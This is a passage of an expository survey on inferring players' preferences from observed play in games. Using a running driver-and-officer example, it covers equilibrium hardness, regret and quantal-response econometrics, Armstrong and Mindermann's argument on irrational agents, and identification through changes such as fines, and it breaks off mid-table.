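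Structure can also make a large game easy. The earlier road game with 20 drivers is an *anonymous game*, because each driver cares only about how many others take each road, not about who they are. Liu summarises what is known about such games:

| Actions per player | Required accuracy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Any fixed number** | Any fixed error | Polynomial time |
| **Two** | Error of $2^{-n^c}$ with $n$ players, for a fixed $c>0$ | PPAD-complete |
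| **Three** | Exact | FIXP-complete |

Liu proved the results in the last two rows. FIXP is the counterpart of PPAD for exact solutions. Exact solutions need a separate class because the probabilities in an equilibrium can be irrational numbers, which no computer can write out in full. With 20 drivers and $c=1$, the error in the second row is about a millionth of the stakes. No driver would change roads for that, so we can infer little about traffic from the hardness of finding such a precise equilibrium. It would be reasonable to model the drivers as being in an approximate equilibrium with an error of a few percent, and an equilibrium with a fixed error of that size is easy to compute.

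Jain's argument also concerns reaching equilibrium from scratch in any game, whereas an analyst usually studies play that has already settled. Frequencies that have been stable for years could be a Nash equilibrium, even if the players would never have found one in a harder game. They could also be something weaker, since no-regret learners can settle into correlated equilibria that aren't Nash equilibria, and computational hardness doesn't show which of the two the analyst is observing.

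### Whether data can reveal complexity

An economist might respond to Jain by keeping the equilibrium assumption and restricting the utilities to those that make the players' problem easy to solve. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, ask whether this restriction would exclude any data.

Echenique and colleagues study a single buyer of indivisible goods. Even if each item has a separate fixed value, choosing the best set within a budget is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard. With 60 items there are about $10^{18}$ possible sets. They prove that if any utility fits a finite list of purchases, then so does one that the buyer can maximise in polynomial time. No such list can therefore support the criticism that real shoppers can't be maximising utility because the problem is too hard.

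A crude construction shows why this is possible. Rank the observed bundles in a way that agrees with the purchases, and value every other bundle as highly as the best observed bundle that it contains. To choose optimally, the buyer only has to go through the list of observed bundles and take the best one that is affordable. With 100 observed purchases, this takes 100 comparisons, however many items the shop sells. (A full proof also has to make larger bundles strictly better, which this version doesn't.)

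The theorem answers a specific objection by showing that intractability alone never makes the theory of utility maximisation inconsistent with finite data. But the utility in the crude construction only encodes the observed purchases. A short argument establishes the objection of Zadimoghaddam and Roth, mentioned earlier, that such a utility need not predict. Suppose the buyer solves hard knapsack problems. If a fitted utility were easy to maximise and also predicted the buyer's choices at new prices, maximising it would solve those problems quickly. That contradicts their hardness, so a fitted utility that is easy to maximise must predict badly. The buyer's actual complexity therefore matters for forecasting, even though no finite list of purchases can reveal it.

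Barman and colleagues ask the same question about two-player games. They measure a game's complexity by its *rank*, the rank of the matrix $A+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the players' payoff tables. A zero-sum game has $A+B=0$, so its rank is 0. Exact equilibria are easy to compute at ranks 0 and 1 but PPAD-hard at rank 3 and above. Good approximations are easy to compute at any fixed rank.

The driver and officer game appears to be as complex as a two-by-two game can be. Adding its two payoff tables gives a matrix of rank 2. But multiplying the officer's utilities by 5/4 and adding terms that don't depend on a player's own action turns it into this game:

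| | Check | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | −2.75, 2.75 | 1, −1 |
| **Obey** | 1.25, −1.25 | 0, 0 |

Every pair of payoffs now sums to zero, but both players' best responses are unchanged. So no record of play in this game could rule out that the players' interests are directly opposed.

In larger games, such a transformation usually doesn't exist, but limited data can have the same effect. A zero-sum game always fits when the observed games are nested and the players' choices are consistent across them. The parallel with buyers does not hold for arbitrary data. Barman and colleagues construct choices that only games of high rank can explain, and they bound the rank needed in terms of how the observed games overlap. So data can sometimes show that a game is complex, but only if the experimenter has observed games that overlap without one containing the other.

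Zadimoghaddam and Roth's reply also applies to games. If a zero-sum model correctly predicted equilibrium play in every variation of a hard game, it would be a fast way to compute those equilibria. The driver and officer game is an exception because its zero-sum version has the same best responses, so that version still predicts play correctly if an action becomes unavailable.

### What people do in small games

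Laboratory experiments test the equilibrium assumption more directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows what Nash equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had subjects play various games once each. One was a version of matching pennies, in which the row player chose Top or Bottom and the column player chose Left or Right:

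| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In two other versions, they changed only the row player's payoff in the top left cell, to 320 or 44. As in Tsebelis's argument about speeding and fines, this shouldn't affect the row player's own equilibrium mix, so the row player should choose Top half the time in all three versions. The subjects behaved quite differently:

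| Row player's payoff from Top and Left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| **320** | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| **44** | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium predicted play in the symmetric version almost perfectly and was fairly close for the column players in the other two. It was badly wrong for the row players in those two, since most of them chose the action whose payoffs looked better.

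An analyst who saw only the observed frequencies and assumed equilibrium would infer opposite preferences for column players whose payoffs were identical. In the second version, the row players chose Top 96% of the time, so the column players would be indifferent only if they gained 24 times as much from choosing correctly against Bottom as against Top. In the third version, the same calculation implies that they gained 11.5 times as much from choosing correctly against Top as against Bottom. Choosing correctly actually gained them 40 in every case. The inference about the row players is much better. In the second version, the inferred gain from choosing Top against Left is 5.25 times the gain from choosing Bottom against Right, and the true ratio is 7.

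Another of their games was the *traveller's dilemma*. Two subjects each claimed an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both received the lower claim, but the subject who had claimed less also received a bonus, which came out of the other's payment. A player always earns more by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether the bonus is large or small. About 80% of subjects claimed the minimum when the bonus was 180 cents, but about 80% claimed the maximum when it was 5 cents.

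These subjects played each game only once and had no chance to learn, so the results are a weaker objection to assuming equilibrium among drivers and officers who have faced each other for years. But the results do count against Jain's explanation of why equilibrium fails, because the row players were nowhere near equilibrium in matching pennies, a four-cell game that a laptop can solve instantly.

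## Weaker assumptions about how players behave

An analyst who gives up Nash equilibrium still needs an assumption that connects what the players want with what they do. The two most common replacements are weaker. *No-regret learning* assumes only that players do well on average over a long period, and *quantal response* assumes that they choose better actions more often than worse ones.

### Regret

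Suppose player $i$ plays the same game for $T$ days, taking action $a_i^t$ on day $t$ while the others take $a_{-i}^t$. The player's average *regret* is

$$\max_{a'}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u_i(a',a_{-i}^t)\ -\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t).$$

A player's regret is what the best single action would have earned against the others' actual moves, minus what the player earned. Suppose the officer checks on one day out of ten, and the driver speeds on four days, including the day of the check. The driver gets $3-4=-1$. Always speeding would have earned $9-4=5$, and always obeying would have earned 0, so the driver's regret is $(5+1)/10=0.6$ a day.

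Keeping regret low doesn't require knowing what the officer wants. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews several simple methods that do it. With *exponential weights*, every action has a weight that grows with what the action would have earned so far, and the player picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. If a player has $k$ actions and payoffs span a range of $h$, the right learning rate keeps the expected regret after $n$ rounds below

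$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}},$$

whatever the other players do. For the driver this is 0.26 a day after 1,000 days and 0.08 after 10,000, provided the driver finds out every evening whether the officer was on the road. The randomness is essential. An officer who could predict the driver would check exactly when the driver speeds, and the driver's regret would then be at least 0.8 a day. Hartline shows that every deterministic method can fail in this way. Jain's objection doesn't apply to no-regret learning, since a laptop can easily run exponential weights.

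If every player's regret goes to zero, the joint frequencies of their actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are joint distributions of recommended actions in which no player would gain by ignoring the recommendations and committing to one action in advance. Reaching the set of correlated equilibria requires *swap regret* to go to zero as well, which also counts what a player could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it. Hartline credits Blum and Mansour with a general way to turn methods that drive regret to zero into methods that also drive swap regret to zero.

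With two actions the standards coincide, because switching to "always speed" changes what the driver does only on the days the driver obeyed. The driver and officer game has only one correlated equilibrium, so if both players' regret vanishes, they end up at the same frequencies as before, 1/4 and 1/5. The analyst then infers the same line as under Nash equilibrium, $c=-4r$, where $r$ is again the driver's gain from speeding when the officer rests and $c$ the gain when the officer checks.

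The two assumptions come apart when the players' choices are correlated. Suppose a long record shows these shares of days:

| | Check | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 3% | 22% |
| **Obey** | 17% | 58% |

The driver still speeds on a quarter of days and the officer still checks on a fifth, but the driver speeds less often on days with checks, perhaps after noticing a pattern in the patrols. This can't be a Nash equilibrium, because the players aren't choosing independently. The driver has no regret if

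$$22r+3c\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad 58r+17c\le 0.$$

The first condition rules out a gain from always obeying, and the second a gain from always speeding. Unless the driver is completely indifferent, both hold only if $r$ is positive and $c$ is between $-7.3r$ and $-3.4r$. The analyst no longer knows the exact ratio of $c$ to $r$ but learns the sign of $r$, since a driver who disliked speeding on an unwatched road would regret having done it mostly there. The officer in the original game would have a regret of 0.08 a day and should eventually change the patrols, but the inference about the driver doesn't depend on the officer playing well.

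### What advertisers' bids reveal

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, applied this idea to the auctions that place advertisements next to search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks them by their bid times a quality score. When someone clicks, the advertiser pays roughly the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine knows everything about these auctions except $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser.

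For any alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the extra clicks the advertiser would have received by bidding $b'$ throughout, and $\Delta C(b')$ the extra cost, with everyone else's bids unchanged. The advertiser's regret is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\ \le\ \Delta C(b')+\epsilon\qquad\text{for every } b'.$$

Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 50 clicks in a week for $60, and a higher bid would have brought 60 clicks for $80. The ten extra clicks would have cost $2 each, so an advertiser without regret values a click at no more than $2. A lower bid would have brought 30 clicks for $30, saving $1.50 for each click lost, so a click is worth at least $1.50 to the same advertiser. If the analyst allows a regret of $5 for the week, the range widens to between $1.25 and $2.50.

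Sometimes no value gives zero regret. If the higher bid had cost only $70, the extra clicks would have been available at $1 each, and a click would have to be worth both at most $1 and at least $1.50. The smallest possible regret is then $3.33, at a value of $1.33. The analyst therefore has to infer value and regret together, as pairs $(v,\epsilon)$. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs that fit the *rationalizable set*. Each alternative bid rules out a half-plane of pairs, so the set is convex.

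The set is also easy to compute. Bids are in whole cents, so there are finitely many alternatives. For each one, Nekipelov and colleagues use the auction data to calculate how clicks and cost would change. For each possible level of regret, they then record the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit on $v$.

Any value under which the bids are a Nash equilibrium also gives zero regret, so the weaker assumption allows every value that equilibrium allows, and each increase in $\epsilon$ admits more. However, it requires surprisingly little extra data. Under weak smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of sampled auctions. This is almost as fast as the error of an earlier method that assumes equilibrium.

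Nekipelov and colleagues studied nine advertising accounts on Bing for a week, choosing accounts that changed their bids often and so probably used algorithms. For each listing, they estimated the advertiser's value as the one that minimized relative regret, which is regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. About 30% of an account's listings had almost no regret or even negative regret, meaning that the changing bids did better than any fixed one. Among the other 70%, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average.

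They interpret the listings with high regret as ones where the algorithm was still learning. That is plausible in a market where new campaigns start every day, but high regret could also mean that the value of a click changed during the week or that the advertiser wanted something other than cheap clicks. The 60% figure depends on choosing the value with the smallest regret, and nobody outside these companies knows what a click was worth to them.

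### Estimates checked against known payoffs

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the payoffs and can check the estimates. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, hid one payoff at a time from an estimation method and compared the estimate with the truth. In one game, the row player chose Up or Down against a column player who chose Left or Right:

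| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | $x$ | 0 |
| **Down** | 9 | 10 |

These are the row player's payoffs, and $x$ is the hidden one. In one session of 200 rounds, the column player chose Left 68% of the time, and the row player chose Up 11% of the time. If the players were in equilibrium, the row player would be indifferent, so $0.68x=9.32$ and $x$ is about 13.7. The whole number that gives the row player the smallest regret is 13, but the true payoff was 10.

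Nisan and Noti noticed that regret rises much faster on one side of this minimum than on the other. If $x$ were 17, the row player would have lost 2.08 a round by choosing Up so rarely, but if $x$ were 10, the loss would have been only 0.33. Their *quantal regret* method therefore averages over all possible values of $x$, weighting each by $e^{-\lambda\cdot\text{regret}}$. With $\lambda=3$, the estimate is 10.2.

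They repeated this for every payoff in 108 sessions of twelve such games, and for the bidders' values in an ad auction experiment. The auctions used either the standard rule for search advertising or the VCG rule, which makes it optimal to bid one's true value. The typical (root mean square) errors were:

| | Equilibrium | Smallest regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-by-two games** | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
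| **Auctions, VCG rule** | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| **Auctions, standard rule** | 9.73 or 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

The auction errors are large given that an earlier analysis of the experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), considers only values from 1 to 60.

Replacing equilibrium with regret barely improved the estimates. In two-by-two games it can't improve them, because the value with the smallest regret is the equilibrium estimate unless the analyst rounds it. The larger improvement came from a new assumption about mistakes, that players are exponentially less likely to behave in ways they would regret more. The results support this assumption for people in experiments, and they held for a wide range of $\lambda$, the rate at which the likelihood falls as regret rises. But the analyst still has to choose $\lambda$. As it grows, the estimate approaches the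 value with the smallest regret, and as it falls towards zero, the estimate approaches the average of the values the analyst thought possible beforehand.

### Frequencies that depend on payoffs

Quantal response applies a similar idea to individual choices. In its most common form, the *logit* model, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda\bar u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda\bar u(a')}},$$

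where $\bar u(a)$ is the action's expected utility against the other players' strategies and $\lambda$ is the player's precision. With $\lambda=0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the player approaches a perfect best response. The players are in a *quantal response equilibrium* when they all respond to each other in this way. (The formula resembles the one from Waugh and colleagues' entropy rule, but here it describes how people choose, not how an analyst picks a forecast.) Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, derive it from errors of perception. Each player misjudges the cost of every action by a random amount from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, and takes the action that looks cheapest.

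Under this model a player's own payoffs affect the player's own behaviour. That fits the row players in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies, who chose Top much more often when its payoff rose, although Nash equilibrium predicted no change. It also makes the frequencies more informative. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(a')}=\lambda\,\bigl[\bar u(a)-\bar u(a')\bigr].$$

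Under Nash equilibrium, an analyst learns only that the actions a player uses are equally good. Now the analyst can read off how much better one is than another, in units of $1/\lambda$. For a driver who speeds a quarter of the time while the officer checks a fifth of the time,

$$-\ln 3=\lambda\,\frac{4r+c}{5}.$$

A driver who cares about nothing would speed half the time, so $r=c=0$ no longer fits. But the analyst still has one equation with two unknowns, even if they know $\lambda$. The driver's choices reveal an average over watched and unwatched days, which the analyst can't split into its two parts.

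To get a unique answer, Liao and colleagues assume that the game is zero-sum, that they know the precision, and that a few parameters determine the payoffs linearly. Suppose the officer wants the exact opposite of what the driver wants. The driver gains $b$ by speeding unwatched, loses $f$ by speeding in front of the officer and gets 0 from obeying. The analyst sees the driver speed 40% of the time and the officer check 60% of the time. The logit formula then gives one equation for each player:

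$$0.4\,b-0.6\,f=-\frac{\ln 1.5}{\lambda},\qquad 0.4\,b+0.4\,f=\frac{\ln 1.5}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.203$, the only solution is $b=1$ and $f=4$. As before, a unique answer requires as many independent equations as parameters. Liao and colleagues prove that this *rank condition* is also sufficient, and it holds here because there are two independent equations and two parameters. A third parameter, such as how much the driver minds a check while obeying, would leave a line of solutions. The officer's behaviour helps reveal the driver's utilities only because the analyst assumes that the two players' interests are opposed.

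### Low stakes or careless players

The assumption that the analyst knows $\lambda$ is hard to justify. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop it and find that payoffs and precision can't be separated. The formula contains only their product, so doubling every payoff and halving the precision leaves the predicted play unchanged. A careful player with low stakes can behave exactly like a careless player with high stakes. In the example, the analyst learns that $f$ is four times $b$ but not how large either is.

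Virk and colleagues fix the scale by assuming they know the length of the parameter vector, which is $\sqrt{b^2+f^2}$ here. With this normalisation, the parameters and the precision are both unique if and only if Liao and colleagues' rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. An error in the assumed length doesn't affect the estimated ratios between the parameters. In simulations, these ratios stayed accurate when the assumed length was between 0.1 and 10 times the true length.

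Virk and colleagues think the ratios are often enough to model behaviour. This seems right as long as the stakes don't change by a fixed amount. Suppose the true utilities, in dollars, are $b=1$ and $f=4$, and an analyst assumes a length of 1. The analyst's estimates of $b=0.24$, $f=0.97$ and a precision of 0.84 fit the observed play perfectly. Then the legislature adds a fine of $5, and the officer keeps checking 60% of the time. The driver would actually speed 27% of the time, but the analyst would predict 5%.

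### Noise that can explain anything

The logit model also assumes a particular kind of noise. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) study a more general model, in which each action's payoff gets a random disturbance that averages zero and the player takes the action with the highest total. Economists had been impressed by how well quantal response equilibrium fitted experiments in which Nash equilibrium failed, such as the traveller's dilemma. Haile and colleagues prove that in any single game, whatever the payoffs, any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of the disturbances. This holds even if the disturbances must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution. Requiring both, as the logit model does, limits the behaviour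 that the model can explain.

Their construction is simple when there are two actions. Suppose speeding is worse than obeying by 2 on average, yet the driver speeds 90% of the time. Let the disturbance to speeding be $+3$ with probability 0.9 and $-27$ with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and leave obeying undisturbed. The driver then speeds exactly when the disturbance is $+3$. The same construction explains any other rate of speeding if we replace 0.9 with that rate and adjust the $-27$ to keep the average at zero.

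The same result rules out inferring payoffs from a single game. If any payoffs can produce any behaviour, then behaviour contains, in their words, "no information whatsoever about underlying payoffs". The analyst who solved for $b$ and $f$ above relied entirely on the logit formula and the zero-sum assumption.

Haile and colleagues argue that testing quantal response, which they don't reject, requires further restrictions, preferably on how the disturbances may differ between related games. Replying to an earlier draft of their paper, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed restricting the choice probabilities directly. Under their restrictions, players choose better actions more often, and raising an action's expected payoff while holding the others fixed makes the player choose it more. These requirements are mild, so they support only modest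 inferences. If a driver speeds a quarter of the time, the analyst can infer that the driver finds speeding worse on average, but not by how much.

Another restriction is that the disturbances stay the same when the payoffs change. Predicting the effect of a fine requires something like this, but the evidence for it is mixed. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually re-estimated the precision for each version of a game, and that one study found that a single distribution predicted poorly across different games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests quantal response on a series of matching pennies games without assuming a shape for the noise. The pooled data contradicted quantal response, but the choices of more than half of the individual subjects did not. Differences between people could explain the pooled result, although a test on one person's choices also has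 less data to detect a failure.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Regret and quantal response assume that players are roughly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can infer without any such assumption. They describe a single person's behaviour as the result of two unknowns. A *reward function* gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* turns the reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. To set aside statistical problems, they assume that the analyst knows the whole policy.

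Consider a driver who always speeds on an empty road and always obeys when an officer is in sight. All of these explanations fit:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To speed without getting fined | Takes the best action |
| To obey on empty roads and get fined on watched ones | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what the policy prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

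For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So the observed policy alone doesn't narrow down what the person wants. Seeing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can be wrong in those too. The ambiguities in earlier work on inferring a single agent's goals were less severe, since watching an *optimal* agent in enough different environments could resolve them.

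This matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result of Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the resulting loss at least half the largest loss any course of action could cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove this result, and this argument is the most original part of their paper. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Preferring simple explanations usually does remove results of this kind, and it seems contrived to suppose that a driver wants fines and systematically fails to get them.

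Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The last two explanations in the table are barely longer than that description, so these empty explanations are among the simplest available. "Wants nothing and follows this policy" adds only a few lines of code. The driver who wants fines is about as complex as the driver who wants to avoid them, because a program can turn one into the other by changing two signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner.

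The remaining step is a conjecture that a *reasonable* explanation, one that matches human judgements about when people are being irrational, is much more complex than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail such an explanation must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so an account that matches one culture's judgements contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

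The argument holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, which is a weakness. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, as is usual, a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. In some languages, the explanation that the driver is sensible might therefore be far more probable than the explanation that he wants fines, but in others the second would be more probable, and we can't tell from the driver's behaviour which language to use.

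People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, such as "drivers don't enjoy fines", and call these *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

### Beliefs about the other players

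In a game, even a perfectly rational player's choice needn't reveal what the player likes best, because the outcome also depends on others. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, gives an example in which player 1 moves first and player 2 responds. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| Player 1's move | Player 2 can then choose |
|---|---|
| **Left** | A (2, 4) or D (0, 3) |
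| **Right** | B (3, 2) or C (0, 3) |

Player 1 likes B best but moves left, expecting that player 2 would answer a move to the right with C. The players end up at A. An observer who treated this as a direct choice of A over B would wrongly infer that player 1 prefers A.

Some preferences can't show up in a player's choices. Lehtinen cites an example by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and Elizabeth then accepts or refuses. Darcy surely prefers acceptance to refusal, but he never gets to choose between them.

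Beliefs make the driver's utilities even harder to infer. Suppose $r=1$ and the driver is indifferent between speeding and obeying. If the driver correctly believes that the officer checks a fifth of the time, then $c=-4$. If the driver instead believes that the officer checks half the time, then $c=-1$, and if the driver believes that the officer checks one day in twenty, then $c=-19$. By adjusting the assumed belief, an analyst can make any negative $c$ fit the same behaviour.

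Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium both remove this freedom by assuming that the players' beliefs are correct. Regret doesn't depend on beliefs, because it compares the payoff a player received with the payoff the player would have received by acting differently. This is an important advantage in a market as changeable as search advertising. But using regret means assuming that the advertiser has learned successfully, at least up to $\epsilon$.

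Lehtinen also points out that an experiment can't use the same choices both to measure preferences and to test the theory of play. When people don't play as predicted, their payoffs may differ from the ones the experimenter specified, or the theory may be wrong. A researcher can measure the payoffs by assuming the theory is right, but those measurements then aren't evidence for the theory.

### The price of a precise answer

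Suppose again that the driver speeds a quarter of the time and the officer checks a fifth of the time, independently of each other. What the analyst can infer about the driver depends on the assumption:

| Assumption about the driver | Utilities that fit |
|---|---|
| **Best response, with correct beliefs** | $4r+c=0$ |
| **Best response, believing that the officer checks half the time** | $r+c=0$ |
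| **Logit with precision 1** | $4r+c=-5.5$ |
| **Logit with precision 10** | $4r+c=-0.55$ |
| **Regret of at most 0.1 a day** | $-2\le 4r+c\le 0.67$ |
| **Chooses the better action more often** | $4r+c<0$ |
| **Unrestricted noise, or unknown rationality** | Any $r$ and $c$ |

Each of the first four assumptions reduces the possibilities to a different line. The driver from the original game, with $r=1$ and $c=-4$, is on only the first of these lines. Every row of the table fits the two frequencies perfectly, so a longer record can't show which assumption is correct. The first four assumptions give more precise answers than the last three only because they are stronger assumptions about the driver than these data can check.

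Other data can sometimes test an assumption about how players behave. Nisan and Noti knew the players' payoffs, so they could compare their estimates with the truth. Their results are a good reason to prefer quantal regret to equilibrium for students bidding in a laboratory. An analyst who uses the same method on Bing's advertisers has to assume that companies with bidding software make the same kinds of mistakes as those students, and the advertisers' bids can't confirm that.

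## What changes in the game can identify

Seeing the same players in a different game can sometimes narrow the utilities that fit their play to a single answer, which watching the same game for longer can't do. Suppose the analyst still can't intervene but sees the game change for outside reasons, such as a new law.

### A fine of known size

As before, let $r$ be the driver's gain from speeding when the officer rests and $c$ the gain when the officer checks. The officer checks a fifth of the time, so $c=-4r$. A legislature then adds a fine of 5 for speeding drivers whom the officer checks. Once play has settled again, the officer checks with probability $q$, and the driver is indifferent if

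$$(1-q)\,r+q\,(c-5)=0.$$

Substituting $c=-4r$ gives

$$r=\frac{5q}{1-5q}.$$

If the officer now checks a tenth of the time, the only utilities that fit both records are the driver's true ones, $r=1$ and $c=-4$. The fine determines the sign of $r$ as well as the scale.

The calculation needs three assumptions, one of which is that the driver's preferences stay the same. Suppose the driver also became busier when the fine came in, so that $r$ rose to 1.5 while $c$ without the fine stayed at −4. The officer would then check one day in seven, and the formula would give $r=2.5$, which is wrong both before and after the change.

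The players must also have reached a new mixed equilibrium. If the analyst measures a 15% rate of checks while the officer is still cutting back, the formula gives $r=3$. If speeding and checks both stop, the formula doesn't apply, and the analyst learns only that $r$ isn't positive.

Finally, the analyst has to know how much utility the driver loses from a fine. If the loss is $f$ units, the same calculation gives $r=f/5$ when the officer checks a tenth of the time. A driver who expects to talk their way out of half the fines has $f=2.5$, and so $r=0.5$. The analyst can infer the sign of $r$ knowing only that the driver dislikes fines, but needs to know $f$ to infer its scale.

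Even when all three assumptions hold, the fine has to be large compared with the stakes for the estimate to be precise. Suppose the analyst knows the old rate of checks exactly and estimates the new one from 100 days. If $r=1$, the estimate of $r$ will typically fall between 0.5 and 1.9. If $r=4$, the officer checks 16% of the time, and the estimate will typically fall between 1.6 and 59.

### When preferences drift

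It is unrealistic to assume that preferences are perfectly stable. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, assume instead that the analyst sees equilibria of several slightly different versions of one underlying game. The analyst knows a limit on how much the versions differ, but not how likely each difference is or how the players choose among several equilibria. The games consistent with these observations form a convex set, so the analyst can compute its *diameter*, the largest difference between corresponding payoffs in any two of the games. Computing the diameter requires solving one manageable optimisation problem for each number in the payoff table.

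For the driver, suppose the analyst knows that obeying is worth 0, and that before and after the fine each payoff from speeding could be up to 0.1 away from its underlying value. The underlying payoffs that fit then depend on the size of the fine:

| Fine | Rate of checks before and after | $r$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 20%, 10% | 0.7 to 1.3 | −5.7 to −2.3 |
| **0.5** | 20%, 18.2% | −1.1 to 3.1 | −12.9 to 4.9 |

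The diameter is 3.4 with the large fine and 17.8 with the small one. Both fines would identify the driver's utilities exactly if there were no drift, but with a little drift, the small fine isn't enough to determine even whether the driver likes speeding on an unwatched road.

Ziani and colleagues also consider an analyst who sees each player's average payoff, such as the time drivers spend in traffic. These averages can reveal even the terms that never affect behaviour, and so whether the players are well off. The analyst needs at least as many different equilibria as the table has cells, which is four for the driver and the officer. If the equilibria are nearly alike, tiny drifts can again produce huge errors.

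In simulations with ten firms that choose how much to produce, the diameter was 35% of a typical firm's marginal cost after one observation, 3.5% after ten and 0.66% after a hundred. But the analyst knew the demand curve and assumed that each firm's marginal cost was constant, so a single output level was enough to calculate a firm's marginal cost, apart from the drift. An analyst who has to infer the whole payoff table starts with much less information.

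### Changes that affect only one player

Some changes do not help identify utilities, however large they are. If the legislature pays every driver 10 a day regardless of what they do, the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one, so play stays the same.

A change in the officer's payoffs doesn't help identify the driver's utilities either, as long as both players are in an exact mixed equilibrium. Suppose the officer gets a bonus of 1 for every speeder caught, which raises the gain from checking a speeder from 3 to 4. The driver's rate of speeding falls from 25% to 20%, but the officer still checks a fifth of the time, because that rate depends only on the driver's utilities. The analyst learns only how large the officer's stakes are compared with the bonus.

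This changes if the driver's choices are noisy. Suppose the driver follows the logit model with a known precision of 1, and that overtime pay leads the officer to check 40% of the time instead of 20%. The analyst sees the driver's rate of speeding fall from 50% to 27%, which gives two equations:

$$0.8\,r+0.2\,c=0,\qquad 0.6\,r+0.4\,c=-1.$$

The only solution is again $r=1$ and $c=-4$. The analyst now learns something new about the driver from each new rate of checks, just as an analyst learns about a buyer from new prices.

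The overtime pay is useful because it matters to the officer and not to the driver. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*, which *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) defines as the assumption that a variable enters one player's payoff function but not the rival's. Lewbel and Tang (2012) suggest the observed part of a firm's fixed costs as a natural example when firms decide whether to enter a market.

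An exclusion restriction is easy to get wrong. Even if the officer checks more often in winter, the season is a poor substitute for overtime pay, because icy roads also make speeding less attractive. The driver would slow down for both reasons, and an analyst who relied on the season would attribute the whole slowdown to the extra checks.

### Two firms and one market

Economists have used exclusion restrictions most in market entry games, where they observe many markets at one time instead of one game before and after a change. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) studies such a game with two firms. The firms know each other's profits, but the analyst doesn't. The analysis is difficult because some markets have more than one equilibrium.

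*Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) uses a simple version. Firm 1 earns $\varepsilon_1$ if it enters alone and $\varepsilon_1-\theta_1$ if both firms enter, and firm 2's profits have the same form. The analyst wants to know $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the harm that each firm suffers from competition. Suppose that $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both 1/2:

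| Profits without competition | Equilibrium | Share of markets |
|---|---|---|
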